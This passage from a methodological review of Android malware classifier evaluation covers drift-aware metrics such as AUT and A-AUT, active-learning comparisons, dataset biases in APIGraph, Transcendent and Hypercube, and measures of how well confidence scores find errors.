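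The experiments used two Android datasets, one from 2014 to 2018 and one from 2021 to 2023, and two feature sets. The Drebin set has 10,000 features, and the Ramda set has 379, chosen to be hard for attackers to manipulate. With active learning and no rejection, DRMD had a higher AUT than the best competitor in 12 of 16 settings, and its average lead was 3.0 points on a 100-point scale.

Almost all of this lead comes from the settings with Ramda features. Averaged over the eight settings for each feature set, DRMD leads by 5.7 points with Ramda and by 0.2 with Drebin. With Drebin features and 400 labels a month on the older dataset, it trails by 8.2 points. A company would care about the Drebin settings, since DRMD also scores much higher with those features.

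DRMD's rewards also count malware ten times as heavily as goodware, to make up for malware's rarity. When McFadden and colleagues added DRMD's components one at a time, this weighting raised AUT by 22 and 16 points on the two datasets with Ramda features. On the same datasets, DRMD without active learning led its competitors by only 10 and 9 points. A supervised network can use the same weighting, but the one in the comparison used an unweighted cross-entropy loss. DRMD's advantage may therefore come from the weighting and not from reinforcement learning.

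The updates also differed. DRMD retrains on a sliding window of the newest 5,000 labelled apps. Adding the window to a version that chose which apps to have labelled raised AUT by 15 points on the newer dataset with Ramda features, but it also increased the number of labels requested from 345 to 947 a month. This result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the window and how much from the extra labels.

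In the full version of DRMD, rejection acts as a learned query strategy. McFadden and colleagues don't compare it directly with uncertainty sampling inside DRMD, but some of their settings come close to a direct comparison. With Drebin features and 400 labels a month on the older dataset, DRMD reached an AUT of 76.1 when uncertainty sampling chose which apps to label and 50 apps a month were rejected. When DRMD labeled its own rejections, topped up or trimmed to 400 by uncertainty, it reached 74.4 with 54 rejections a month. On the newer dataset, the corresponding figures are 79.8 with 50 rejections and 79.0 with 31, so the learned strategy shows no advantage in either case.

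### Repeated runs

McFadden and colleagues ran each setting once and argue that 172 settings together make up for random variation. The settings do show that a trend isn't confined to one of them, but they reuse two datasets and the same fixed random seeds, so chance can skew many of their results in the same way. The figure after the ± in their averages, as in 2.96 ± 4.80, is the variation between settings, whereas in Haque and colleagues' tables it is the variation between runs of a single setting.

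A seed fixes the random choices in an experiment, such as a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training apps. In active learning, small differences can grow from month to month. Slightly different scores in January change which apps get labeled, which changes the February classifier and the labels it requests. Repeating an experiment therefore means rerunning every month with a new seed, because retraining only the last classifier would miss most of the variation.

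How many runs are enough depends on the difference one hopes to detect. If each strategy has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With five runs, the standard error on APIGraph, where $s$ is about 0.3 points, is 0.2, so a lead of one point is unlikely to be luck. On AndroZoo, $s$ is about 1.6 and the standard error is 1.0, so the same lead could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 20 runs of each strategy. Researchers can often use fewer runs by giving both strategies the same seeds and the same initial classifier, which cancels some of the random variation.

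### Paired monthly differences

Repeating runs with more seeds can show whether a strategy would win again on the same data, but not whether it would win in other months.

Months differ greatly in difficulty, so strategies should be compared within each month. Suppose strategy A has an F1 of 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.60 in four months, and strategy B has 0.88, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.58. A is ahead every month, by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, and the mean of these paired differences, 0.02, has a standard error of only 0.004. If the scores were treated as two unrelated groups, the standard error would be about 0.10, and the same difference would be hard to distinguish from noise.

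This calculation treats the months as independent, which they are not. After uncertainty sampling passed over Mecor in June 2014, its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. If Chen and colleagues' method led by 15 points in each of those six months, this one missed family would supply 1.4 of its 4.25-point average lead. A common approximation for the number of independent months is

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

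where $T$ is the number of months and $\rho$ is the correlation between one month's difference and the next. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 66 test months of APIGraph count as 22 and the 18 of AndroZoo as only six. A plot of the monthly differences would let readers see whether a lead is steady or comes from one episode. The four main experiments here report averages and, in some cases, monthly curves for each method, but no analysis of the paired differences.

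### Equal tuning effort

Researchers usually give their own method more attention than the methods they compare it with. Chen and colleagues searched 768 combinations of settings for their own method, 64 for boosted trees, 20 for the plain network and seven for the linear classifier. They tuned and tested on different months, which keeps lucky picks from inflating the test results, but a wider search can still find settings that really are better.

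Their work on CADE shows how much a competing method can improve with effort. With its original setup and 200 labels a month, CADE had an F1 of 84.5% on APIGraph. After they tuned it, changed its encoder and added a neural network that works on the embeddings, its F1 rose to 89.3%, still with a cold start. This 4.8-point gain is larger than the new method's lead over the best published competitor.

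The other experiments are less even. McFadden and colleagues reused Kan and colleagues' settings for Drebin and DeepDrebin on newer apps and on Ramda features. Haque and colleagues tried many flip rates for CITADEL on APIGraph, and F1 rose from 90.2% with no flips to 93.5% at the best rates, then fell at higher ones. The best value matches their main result, which suggests they chose the rates using the test months. Minnei and colleagues also tested active learning with pseudo-labels and report gains at small budgets, but for each strategy they compare only the best of up to eight pseudo-label variants with a single version without pseudo-labels.

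Giving every method the same number of trials is a start, but it isn't quite equal effort, since seven trials may be enough to tune a linear classifier with one important setting and far too few for a network with seven. Showing how each method's test score rises with the number of trials run on the tuning months is more informative. If a new system is ahead only after hundreds of trials, a company that can run only 20 should probably choose something else.

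## Measuring performance over time and across datasets

A replay can produce dozens of monthly F1 scores for each strategy, so most experiments reduce them to a single number, usually the Area Under Time (AUT), which Pendlebury and colleagues introduced with their three constraints on dates and malware share. But the AUT also depends on the dataset and the starting date, and changing either can change which classifier scores highest.

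### Computing the AUT

Let $f_k$ be the value of a metric such as F1 in test month $k$, and $N$ the number of test months. Then

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1+f_N}{2}+\sum_{k=2}^{N-1}f_k\right)$$

Area under time (AUT) is the area under straight lines joining the monthly scores, divided by the number of intervals between months. Suppose classifier A has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in five successive months, and classifier B scores 0.7 in all five. For A, half the sum of the first and last scores is 0.70, and the three scores in between add up to 2.10. Dividing the total of 2.80 by the four intervals gives an AUT of 0.70. B's AUT is also 0.70.

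The AUT differs slightly from an ordinary average because the first and last months count half as much as the others. One month at 0.9 followed by four at 0.7 gives an average of 0.74 but an AUT of 0.725. The weighting makes little difference over 24 months.

A month's weight doesn't depend on how many apps it contains, so a month with very few apps can distort the result. Pendlebury and colleagues had fewer apps for the last three months of 2016, and they partly attribute the drop in their curves during those months to the smaller samples. They recommend making test periods as short as possible while keeping at least 1,000 apps in each.

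AUT also depends on whether each point on the curve covers one month or everything since the test began. Suppose A's and B's scores are recall, and every month brings the same amount of malware. A's cumulative recall is then 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, which gives an AUT of 0.80. B's cumulative recall stays at 0.70, so its AUT is also 0.70. A would seem ten points better, although both caught the same share of malware over the five months. Pendlebury and colleagues prefer monthly values and ask researchers to mark any AUT that uses cumulative ones.

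### What equal AUTs can hide

A company that replaces its classifier every two months would prefer A, and one that keeps it for longer would prefer B. A third classifier, C, has the same AUT and a different problem:

| Classifier | Monthly F1 | AUT | Worst month | Slope per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |
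| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0 |

The slope distinguishes A from B but not B from C, because C fails suddenly and then recovers, as a classifier might when it encounters a new malware family and then gets labels for it. C's score in its worst month shows the failure, and a plot of the monthly scores shows when it happened and how long it lasted.

Performance curves cross in real data too. In a two-year test by Pendlebury and colleagues, DeepDrebin had a higher AUT than Drebin (0.64 versus 0.58), but Drebin was ahead for the first few months. The researchers suggest that a company unable to retrain could start with Drebin and switch to DeepDrebin later.

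An AUT based on F1 also hides which kinds of errors a classifier makes. When Pendlebury and colleagues increased the share of malware in Drebin's training set to 50%, its AUT rose to 0.64, the same as DeepDrebin's when trained with 10% malware. Over the two years, Drebin raised 3,728 false alarms and missed 1,793 malicious apps, while DeepDrebin raised 968 false alarms and missed 3,291 malicious apps. Few companies would consider these two classifiers equally good, so evaluations should report monthly false positive and false negative rates alongside the AUT.

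### When the classifier keeps changing

Pendlebury and colleagues designed the AUT to measure how well a classifier withstands drift without retraining. Once engineers update the classifier, the AUT measures the classifier and its update policy together. Drebin's AUT of 0.708 therefore doesn't show that it is more robust than DeepDrebin, whose AUT was 0.64, because Drebin received 709 labels over two years and DeepDrebin received none. Pendlebury and colleagues didn't run active learning with DeepDrebin, so we don't know which classifier would have the higher AUT with equal labels.

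A flat curve is ambiguous for the same reason. An F1 of 0.8 every month could come from a classifier that hardly decays, or from one that would lose ten points a month if retraining stopped. The difference matters to a company whose analysts may fall behind. Researchers could measure the decay by saving each month's classifier and also testing it, unchanged, on the following months. This takes no extra training, and a replay already has the labels.

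### Two datasets for the same years

An AUT also describes the data behind it. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared the two Android datasets APIGraph and Transcendent, which both obey Pendlebury and colleagues' constraints. They used only the years 2014 to 2018, which both datasets cover. Five classifiers each trained on one year and classified the apps of the next, without active learning. This table gives their AUTs, averaged over the four possible pairs of years:

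| Classifier | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Ramda | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

HCC is Chen, Ding and Wagner's contrastive classifier. MalScan measures how central certain sensitive API calls are in an app's function-call graph, and Ramda is a neural network that uses the small feature set from the DRMD experiments. Each of the five scores 16 to 20 points higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. A paper reporting 0.88 on APIGraph and one reporting 0.72 on Transcendent may therefore have tested equally good classifiers, or even the same one.

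The two datasets are about the same size, but their creators built them differently:

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Date of an app | First submission to VirusTotal | Last change to the app's code file |
| Detections needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
| Main source of goodware | Google Play | Google Play |
| Main sources of malware | VirusShare, a malware collection (82%) | Google Play (49%), the Chinese store Anzhi (38%) |

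Chow and colleagues also measured family overlap, the share of a month's malware samples that belong to families in the training set. If a month has 60 samples from one known family, 10 from another and 30 from a new one, the overlap is 70%. With 2014 as the training year, overlap fell steadily in the Transcendent dataset as new families replaced old ones, but showed no clear trend in APIGraph. The drift in a dataset therefore depends on how its creators collected the apps as well as on how malware changed in those years.

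Papers can use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Haque and colleagues count 32,089 malicious and 290,505 harmless apps in APIGraph. The version that Alam and colleagues used after removing duplicates has 16,788 malicious and 205,011 harmless apps, which lowers the share of malware from 9.9% to 7.6%. F1 scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Which date an app gets

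An app can be dated by when its developers built it, when they uploaded it to a store, or when VirusTotal or AndroZoo first recorded it, which may be much later. The date chosen determines which month the app is assigned to and whether it falls within the dataset's years.

Transcendent uses each app's build date, taken from the last-modified date of its code file. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Pendlebury and colleagues checked 25,000 of their apps from 2014 to 2016 and found that the build date always matched the date of VirusTotal's first report, but this is weak evidence that build dates are reliable for newer apps.

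Build dates also make a dataset depend on when somebody collects it. Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent three times from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025, and three times from only the apps it already had in 2019. The years, build dates and monthly amount of malware were the same. In the 2025 versions, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families known from the training year. Old malware keeps reappearing, and a copy that AndroZoo found in 2023 can still carry a build date from 2017.

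VirusTotal and AndroZoo dates have a different problem in that they often don't match the month when an app was uploaded to the store. Chow and colleagues measured this on about 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. For each month, they calculated the cosine similarity between the set of apps uploaded to the store and the set that VirusTotal first received. If each set has 100 apps and they share 20, the similarity is 0.20. The yearly averages were between 0.13 and 0.23 for VirusTotal, and between 0.24 and 0.76 for the dates on which AndroZoo downloaded the apps.

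If VirusTotal's dates lagged the upload dates by a constant delay, it would be easy to correct them by moving each one back by the same amount. Chow and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to shift and stretch the timelines to fit as closely as possible. Even then, VirusTotal's dates for malware in 2023 fitted the upload dates no better than random later dates did. They recommend using upload dates because these show what a store contained at a given time.

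The dates matter even more in active learning because they determine when an app can become training data. Suppose a developer builds a malicious app in March and uploads it in June. A replay that orders apps by build date can send this one to an analyst in March. The query strategy can then get credit for recognising similar apps in April, even though no analyst could have seen the first one until June.

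### Which store the apps come from

Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware comes from Google Play, but only 10% of its malware does. To see what such a mixture does, Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and as many again from a group of other stores and collections. They trained each classifier on 20,000 apps and tested it on 5,000, with these average F1 scores over three samples:

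| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other sources | Other sources | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other sources | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other sources | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Malware and goodware from different sources | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Malware and goodware from different sources | Sources swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

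When all the malware comes from one group and all the goodware from the other, Drebin reaches an F1 of 0.899, higher than on either group alone. If the sources are swapped in the test set, so that the malware comes from the second group and the goodware from the first, its F1 falls to 0.082. Flagging every app as malware would give a higher F1 than that on any test set with more than about 4% malware. Drebin had mostly learned to recognise where an app came from, which led to wrong classifications after the swap.

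The middle rows show a different problem. Both classes come from the same source, so a classifier can't use the source to infer the label, but one trained on Google Play still does badly on apps from elsewhere. Chow and colleagues had too few apps to keep them in date order, so differences in age between the two groups may account for part of the drop.

They recommend taking malware and goodware from the same store, and reporting results separately for each store if there are several. Keeping the mix of stores constant over time would also help in active learning experiments. If a dataset's creators add a new store halfway through, a strategy that selects unfamiliar apps may use its labeling budget on apps from that store, and the experiment would then measure adaptation to a change in data collection.

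### How many scanners must agree

A VirusTotal threshold also determines which apps a dataset excludes. A threshold of four excludes a small share of all apps in AndroZoo, but over 56% of those that at least one scanner flags. Malware that 15 scanners recognise is probably also easier for a classifier to recognise.

Chow and colleagues rebuilt both datasets with thresholds of 2, 4 and 15 and tested HCC on them. On APIGraph, HCC's AUT was 0.84 with the original threshold of 15, 0.83 with a threshold of 4 and 0.77 with a threshold of 2. The gap was wider over the last 18 months, when the AUTs were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. A high threshold can therefore make a classifier seem to age more slowly than it does.

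On Transcendent, HCC's AUT was 0.46 with the original threshold of four, 0.45 with a threshold of two and 0.50 with 15. Chow and colleagues don't consider these differences statistically significant. Transcendent has only 75 samples for December 2016, and they report that without that month, AUT was 0.49 with the original threshold and 0.56 with 15. However, dropping one of 48 months would raise an average of 0.46 by only about 0.01 even if F1 in that month was zero, so the two sets of figures probably cover different periods.

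The threshold explains little of the gap between the datasets. Applying Transcendent's threshold to APIGraph lowers HCC's AUT by one point, and applying APIGraph's threshold to Transcendent raises it by about four, but the original results are 38 points apart. Dates and markets are more likely causes, but Chow and colleagues didn't change them one after another until the two datasets gave the same result, so we can't say how much each contributes.

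They recommend a threshold of two detections, the lowest that earlier research found stable, because it excludes the least malware. The drawback is that an app with two detections may be a harmless one that two scanners got wrong, rather than malware that is hard to recognise. Both kinds of app lower the measured F1, so F1 alone can't distinguish them, but only the hard malware makes the test more realistic.

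### How many apps are enough

The creators of APIGraph and Transcendent gave no reason for the size of their datasets. Chow and colleagues calculate a minimum for each month with the formula that pollsters use for the margin of error:

$$n=\frac{n_0}{1+(n_0-1)/M}, \qquad n_0=\frac{z^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of apps available, $e$ is the margin of error, $z$ is the constant for the confidence level, and $p$ is the share to be estimated, set to 0.5 as the worst case. For a month with 200,000 apps, a margin of 1.5 percentage points and 99% confidence ($z=2.576$), $n_0$ is 7,373 and $n$ is 7,111. One tenth of the sample should be malware.

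For 2014 to 2018, this comes to 389,920 apps, including about 650 malicious ones a month. APIGraph averages 373 malicious apps a month and Transcendent 439, so both fall short. DADA, an earlier method for building representative datasets, doesn't account for the malware share and needs only 27,951 apps, but these include just 87 malicious ones a month.

The formula ensures that the sample can estimate the share of apps with some property, but not that it can compare two classifiers precisely. At a recall of 80%, the standard error of one month's recall is about 1.6 points with 650 malicious apps and 4.3 points with 87. Both figures assume independent samples, but malware often arrives in groups of near-copies, so the real uncertainty is larger.

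### Hypercube

Chow and colleagues surveyed the Android datasets in use and found that 95% violate at least three of the recommendations they propose. They built a new dataset, Hypercube, to show that their recommendations can be followed. The first release has 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023, of which 16,184 are malware. All the apps come from Google Play, each counts towards the month it was uploaded, and the monthly sample size follows from the formula above.

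The first release of Hypercube used a threshold of four detections. McFadden and colleagues used this release as the newer of their two datasets for DRMD. *More Is Never Less* uses an extended release with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and a threshold of two, and describes it as the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection that its researchers know of. Chow and colleagues showed that the threshold can change the AUT, so results from the two releases aren't interchangeable.

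Restricting the data to Google Play stops classifiers from using an app's source as a shortcut, but it also limits what the results apply to. The market experiment suggests that a classifier that does well on Hypercube could still do badly in a Chinese store. Other stores are absent partly because AndroZoo collected from them irregularly in those years. The 10% malware share is a convention, and Chow and colleagues warn that the estimates behind it may be out of date.

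The last year's data needs some caution too. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, also searched AndroZoo for Google Play malware, but required five detections and kept only one version of each app. When they collected their data in 2025, they found fewer than 100 malicious apps a year from 2024 onwards. Much of Hypercube's 2024 malware therefore probably consists of apps that few scanners recognised, or further versions of the same apps.

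### A lucky starting year

Even within one dataset, results depend on the year in which training starts. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. The training year may happen to be unusually informative, or little may change in the year after it. Drebin and DeepDrebin trade places several times:

| Training year, test year | APIGraph: Drebin | APIGraph: DeepDrebin | Transcendent: Drebin | Transcendent: DeepDrebin |
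|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| A-AUT | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |

The last row is the Average Area Under Time (A-AUT), which Chow and colleagues propose as a replacement for a single AUT. It consists of the mean and the standard deviation of the AUT over $k$ starting dates:

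$$\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{AUT}_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\mathrm{AUT}_i-\mu\right)^2}$$

If a dataset covers $|D|$ months, and each classifier trains on $n_T$ months and is tested on the next $n_E$, the number of starting dates is $k=\lfloor(|D|-n_E)/n_T\rfloor$, provided the test period is at least as long as the training period. For example, a five-year dataset with one year each for training and testing gives four starting dates.

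On Transcendent, Drebin has a higher mean and a smaller spread than DeepDrebin, but a researcher who had only the apps from 2017 and 2018 would have recommended DeepDrebin. Drebin's average lead of 0.02 comes almost entirely from the 2017 test and shrinks to 0.003 without it. The standard error of the average lead, calculated from the differences within each year, is also about 0.02.

The ± in an A-AUT shows how much a classifier's results vary from year to year, rather than this standard error. Most of that variation may come from differences between the years. All five classifiers did much worse on Transcendent's 2017 apps than on those from 2018. One classifier can beat another every year even when both have a wide spread, so a comparison needs the difference between them for each starting date. Chow and colleagues ask for the individual AUTs whenever two A-AUTs are close.

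Averaging over starting dates doesn't remove the influence of the dataset, since DeepDrebin has the higher A-AUT on APIGraph. The length of the test also matters. Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps from the same five years, training both classifiers on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps up to 2018. Drebin led by 11 points, compared with its two-point lead after one year.

The results on Hypercube's first release cover only two starting dates. HCC had the highest AUT when trained on 2021 data (0.620), and MalScan had the highest when trained on 2022 data (0.645, against HCC's 0.561). HCC has the highest average, 0.590 ± 0.030 against MalScan's 0.570 ± 0.075, but with only two values, each spread is half the difference between them.

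Tegegn and Rubin found similar instability over a longer period. They ran six published detectors on Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, training on two years and testing on the next two. F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. They repeated the experiment with malware from VirusShare, for 18 splits in all. Each detector beat the others on some metric in at least one split. Detectors with very different features tended to do well or badly on the same splits, so the data seemed to matter more than the detector's design.

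A deliberately naive classifier, built as a check, sees only the names of the packages into which developers sort an app's code. These names don't show what the code does, and anybody can change them. Yet the classifier did about as well as the published detectors, and sometimes better. A high AUT on a carefully sampled dataset can therefore come from superficial patterns.

### Several starting dates for active learning

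Chow and colleagues trained each classifier once per starting date and didn't test active learning. Most active learning experiments still use a single starting date. On APIGraph, the first training year is usually 2012. *More Is Never Less* also uses only one starting date on Hypercube, with 2021 for training, half of 2022 for tuning and the next 30 months for testing.

Changing the starting date of a test can change which query strategy looks best. When the first classifier is trained on apps from 2012, the malware family Mecor appears in June 2014, during the first year of the test, and gives Chen, Ding and Wagner's method a large lead over uncertainty sampling. If the first classifier were trained on all the labelled apps from 2014 instead, its training data would already include Mecor, and that part of the lead would disappear.

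The A-AUT can be used for active learning if each starting date gets its own run of the whole monthly loop. Cutting one long run into yearly pieces tests something different. By the start of 2016, a loop whose first classifier trained on 2012 data has collected three years of labels chosen by its own strategy, while a loop that begins in 2016 starts with a fully labelled year. Both situations occur in practice, but the amount of starting data may favour one strategy, as the reversal between random and entropy sampling on EMBER suggested.

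If researchers use one year of APIGraph for training, six months for tuning and two years for testing, the dataset's seven years allow four start dates, in January 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2015. Comparing eight strategies with five random seeds then takes 160 runs, each with two years of monthly retraining. Researchers also have to repeat the tuning for each start date. If they reused settings chosen on apps from 2015 for the runs that begin in 2012, those settings would reflect data from the runs' own test period.

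Each test period shares a year with the next, so the four runs aren't independent samples. Even if the monthly differences between two strategies were independent, the average of the four runs would be only as informative as an average over about 2.3 separate test periods. The usual standard error, which divides by the square root of four, would be about a quarter too small. One long-lasting attack can also affect two neighbouring runs and look like a repeated result.

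One-year test periods wouldn't overlap, but the apps used to test one run would still be part of the training data for the next. Tegegn and Rubin's ten Google Play splits, drawn from 13 years of apps, have the same limitation because neighbouring splits share three of their four years. If a strategy leads from every starting date, its lead didn't depend on one lucky year, but four overlapping runs are too few to estimate how often it would lead in future.

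## Testing whether confidence scores find the errors

Most query strategies rank new apps by a score that should be highest for apps the classifier gets wrong. F1 doesn't show whether the score does this, because a strong classifier can make up for a poor ranking. Suppose 1,000 new apps arrive in a month and analysts can label 50. A strong classifier makes 20 errors, and its score is no better than chance, so the analysts find one error on average. A weak classifier makes 100 errors, and the analysts use its score to find 30 of them. After the corrections, the strong classifier has 19 errors left and the weak one has 70, even though only the weak classifier's score helped the analysts find errors.

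AURORA, a set of measures by Herzog and colleagues, tests the confidence score separately. In a replay, the program has every app's prediction, true label and score, so it can check whether the wrong predictions were the least certain. The results below come from the October 2026 version, which covers many more classifiers than earlier versions.

### Ten predictions with three errors

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, three of them wrong, and we rank all ten from most to least certain. Ranking A puts the errors in places 1, 9 and 10, and ranking B puts them in places 6, 7 and 8. A perfect ranking would put them in places 8, 9 and 10.

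Now accept only the most certain prediction, then the two most certain, and so on. The share accepted is the coverage, and the error rate among the accepted predictions is the selective risk. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve:

| Predictions accepted | Ranking A | Ranking B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
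| 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 22.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average (area under the curve) | 32.4% | 14.6% | 6.5% |

If $E_j$ is the number of errors among the $j$ most certain of $n$ predictions, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{E_j}{j}$$

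Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, because the errors must still be included at the end. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv therefore subtract the area of the perfect ranking in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). The remainder is the excess area (E-AURC), which Herzog and colleagues multiply by 100. Scaled this way, it is 25.9 for ranking A and 8.1 for ranking B. A random ranking would average 23.5, so A is worse than chance by this measure.

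AURORA's second measure is the share of errors found within the labelling budget. If analysts can check the two least certain predictions, they find two of the three errors with ranking A and none with ranking B. Checking two predictions at random would find 20% of the errors on average. Ranking A is therefore better by this measure, and ranking B by the first. An analyst with time for two checks should prefer A, while a company that wants to act automatically on the five most certain predictions should prefer B.

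A's excess area is so large because an error in first place counts at every coverage. With ten predictions, it weighs 29 times as much as an error in last place. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve as the main measure for any method that tries to detect a classifier's errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, objected that this area gives confident errors too much weight. It divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. By this measure, A and B are almost equal, with areas of 0.13 and 0.12.

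Herzog and colleagues keep the older measure because rejection never catches the most confident errors. In their data, the two measures rank the scores similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the size of the differences depends on the measure. DRMD trails DeepDrebin by 0.87 points of excess area and by 0.26 on Traub and colleagues' measure.

The excess area also depends on the error rate. A random ranking has an excess area of about 1.0 at an error rate of 1%, and about 7.7 at 8%. A low value can therefore come from an accurate classifier with a poor ranking, although the measure was supposed to separate ranking quality from accuracy.

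A value of zero may also be impossible to reach. If two apps have identical features but different labels, the classifier gets one of them wrong and has to give both the same score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, separate this unavoidable error from ranking error, which a better score could remove. They also show that the usual way of correcting overconfident probabilities does little to improve the ranking. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a network's outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It may turn confidences of 0.99 and 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.80, but the first prediction still ranks above the second.

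### F1 after rejection and monthly trends

Both measures so far rank a month's apps after all have arrived. A company that wants to hold back uncertain apps as they arrive needs a threshold in advance. AURORA sets one each month from the uncertainty scores of the previous six months, without using their labels. For a quota of 400 apps a month, the threshold is the 2,400th-highest score in those six months. The program rejects every new app that scores above the threshold and calculates F1 on the rest.

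As MaMaDroid's results showed, rejection can lower F1 by holding back malware that the classifier had caught. Holding back correctly classified goodware leaves F1 unchanged. The effect on F1 therefore depends on which correct predictions are rejected, and the first two measures don't account for this.

The remaining measures are trends. Herzog and colleagues calculate the slope between every pair of months and take the median, known as the Theil–Sen slope. If F1 is 0.50, 0.48, 0.20 and 0.44 in four successive months, the median slope is −0.02 a month, while a least-squares line has a slope of −0.046 because of the one bad month.

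They apply this slope to three monthly series. The first is F1 without rejection. The second is the failure AUROC, the probability that a misclassified app has a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one. It is 0.5 for a random score and doesn't depend on the error rate. The third compares the share of apps rejected with the share that would meet the quota, to show whether the analysts' workload stays at the level the company planned.

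### Sixteen scores on Hypercube

The main experiment used the extended release of Hypercube. Ten classifiers trained on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021 and received 400 new labels a month from January 2022. Scores from the first half of 2022 were used only to set the first threshold, so the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Herzog and colleagues ran everything with five random seeds.

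Two of the classifiers, CADE and HCC (Chen, Ding and Wagner's contrastive classifier), had two scores each. Four versions of Transcendent, built on Drebin and DeepDrebin, brought the total to sixteen. Most of the neural networks used softmax confidence, which is the larger of the two class probabilities, so ranking by it is uncertainty sampling. DRMD ran as an ordinary classifier, without its learned option to reject apps.

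This table shows ten of the sixteen scores. On average, 400 apps were 11.7% of a month's arrivals, so random choice would find 11.7% of the errors, and a threshold that met the quota would reject 11.7% of the apps:

| Classifier and score | F1 | Excess area | Errors among the 400 least certain | F1 after rejection | Apps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 43.6% | 10.3% |
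| Ramda | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | 34.2% | 11.2% |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| HCC, pseudo loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 43.2% | 16.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 31.1% | 9.9% |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin (five models) | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 42.5% | 12.7% |
| CADE, softmax | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | 2.7% | 23.6% |
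| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 10.9% |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | 23.1% | 10.1% |

DRMD has the highest F1, and DeepDrebin has the lowest excess area. DRMD's ranking is weak at the top: 13.0% of its most certain 1% of predictions are wrong, compared with a typical error rate of 8.1% over all predictions. But DRMD also has a slightly larger share of its errors among the 400 least certain apps than any other classifier. It resembles ranking A, with some errors at the top and many near the bottom.

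All sixteen confidence scores find more errors than random selection would, but each finds less than a third of the total. A month with 3,400 apps and an 8.1% error rate would have about 275 errors. Labeling DeepDrebin's 400 least certain apps would find 83 of them, compared with 32 for a random 400 and all 275 for a perfect ranking.

At that error rate, a random ranking would have an excess area of about 7.8. DeepDrebin's 4.53 is clearly better, while CADE's distance score is about as bad as chance. Among the 1% of apps closest to the training data by CADE distance, 16.8% of the predictions are wrong. The error rate among accepted apps falls below the average only when the company accepts about 35% of the apps. As noted earlier, errors occur at low CADE distances, so filtering by distance would let many of them through.

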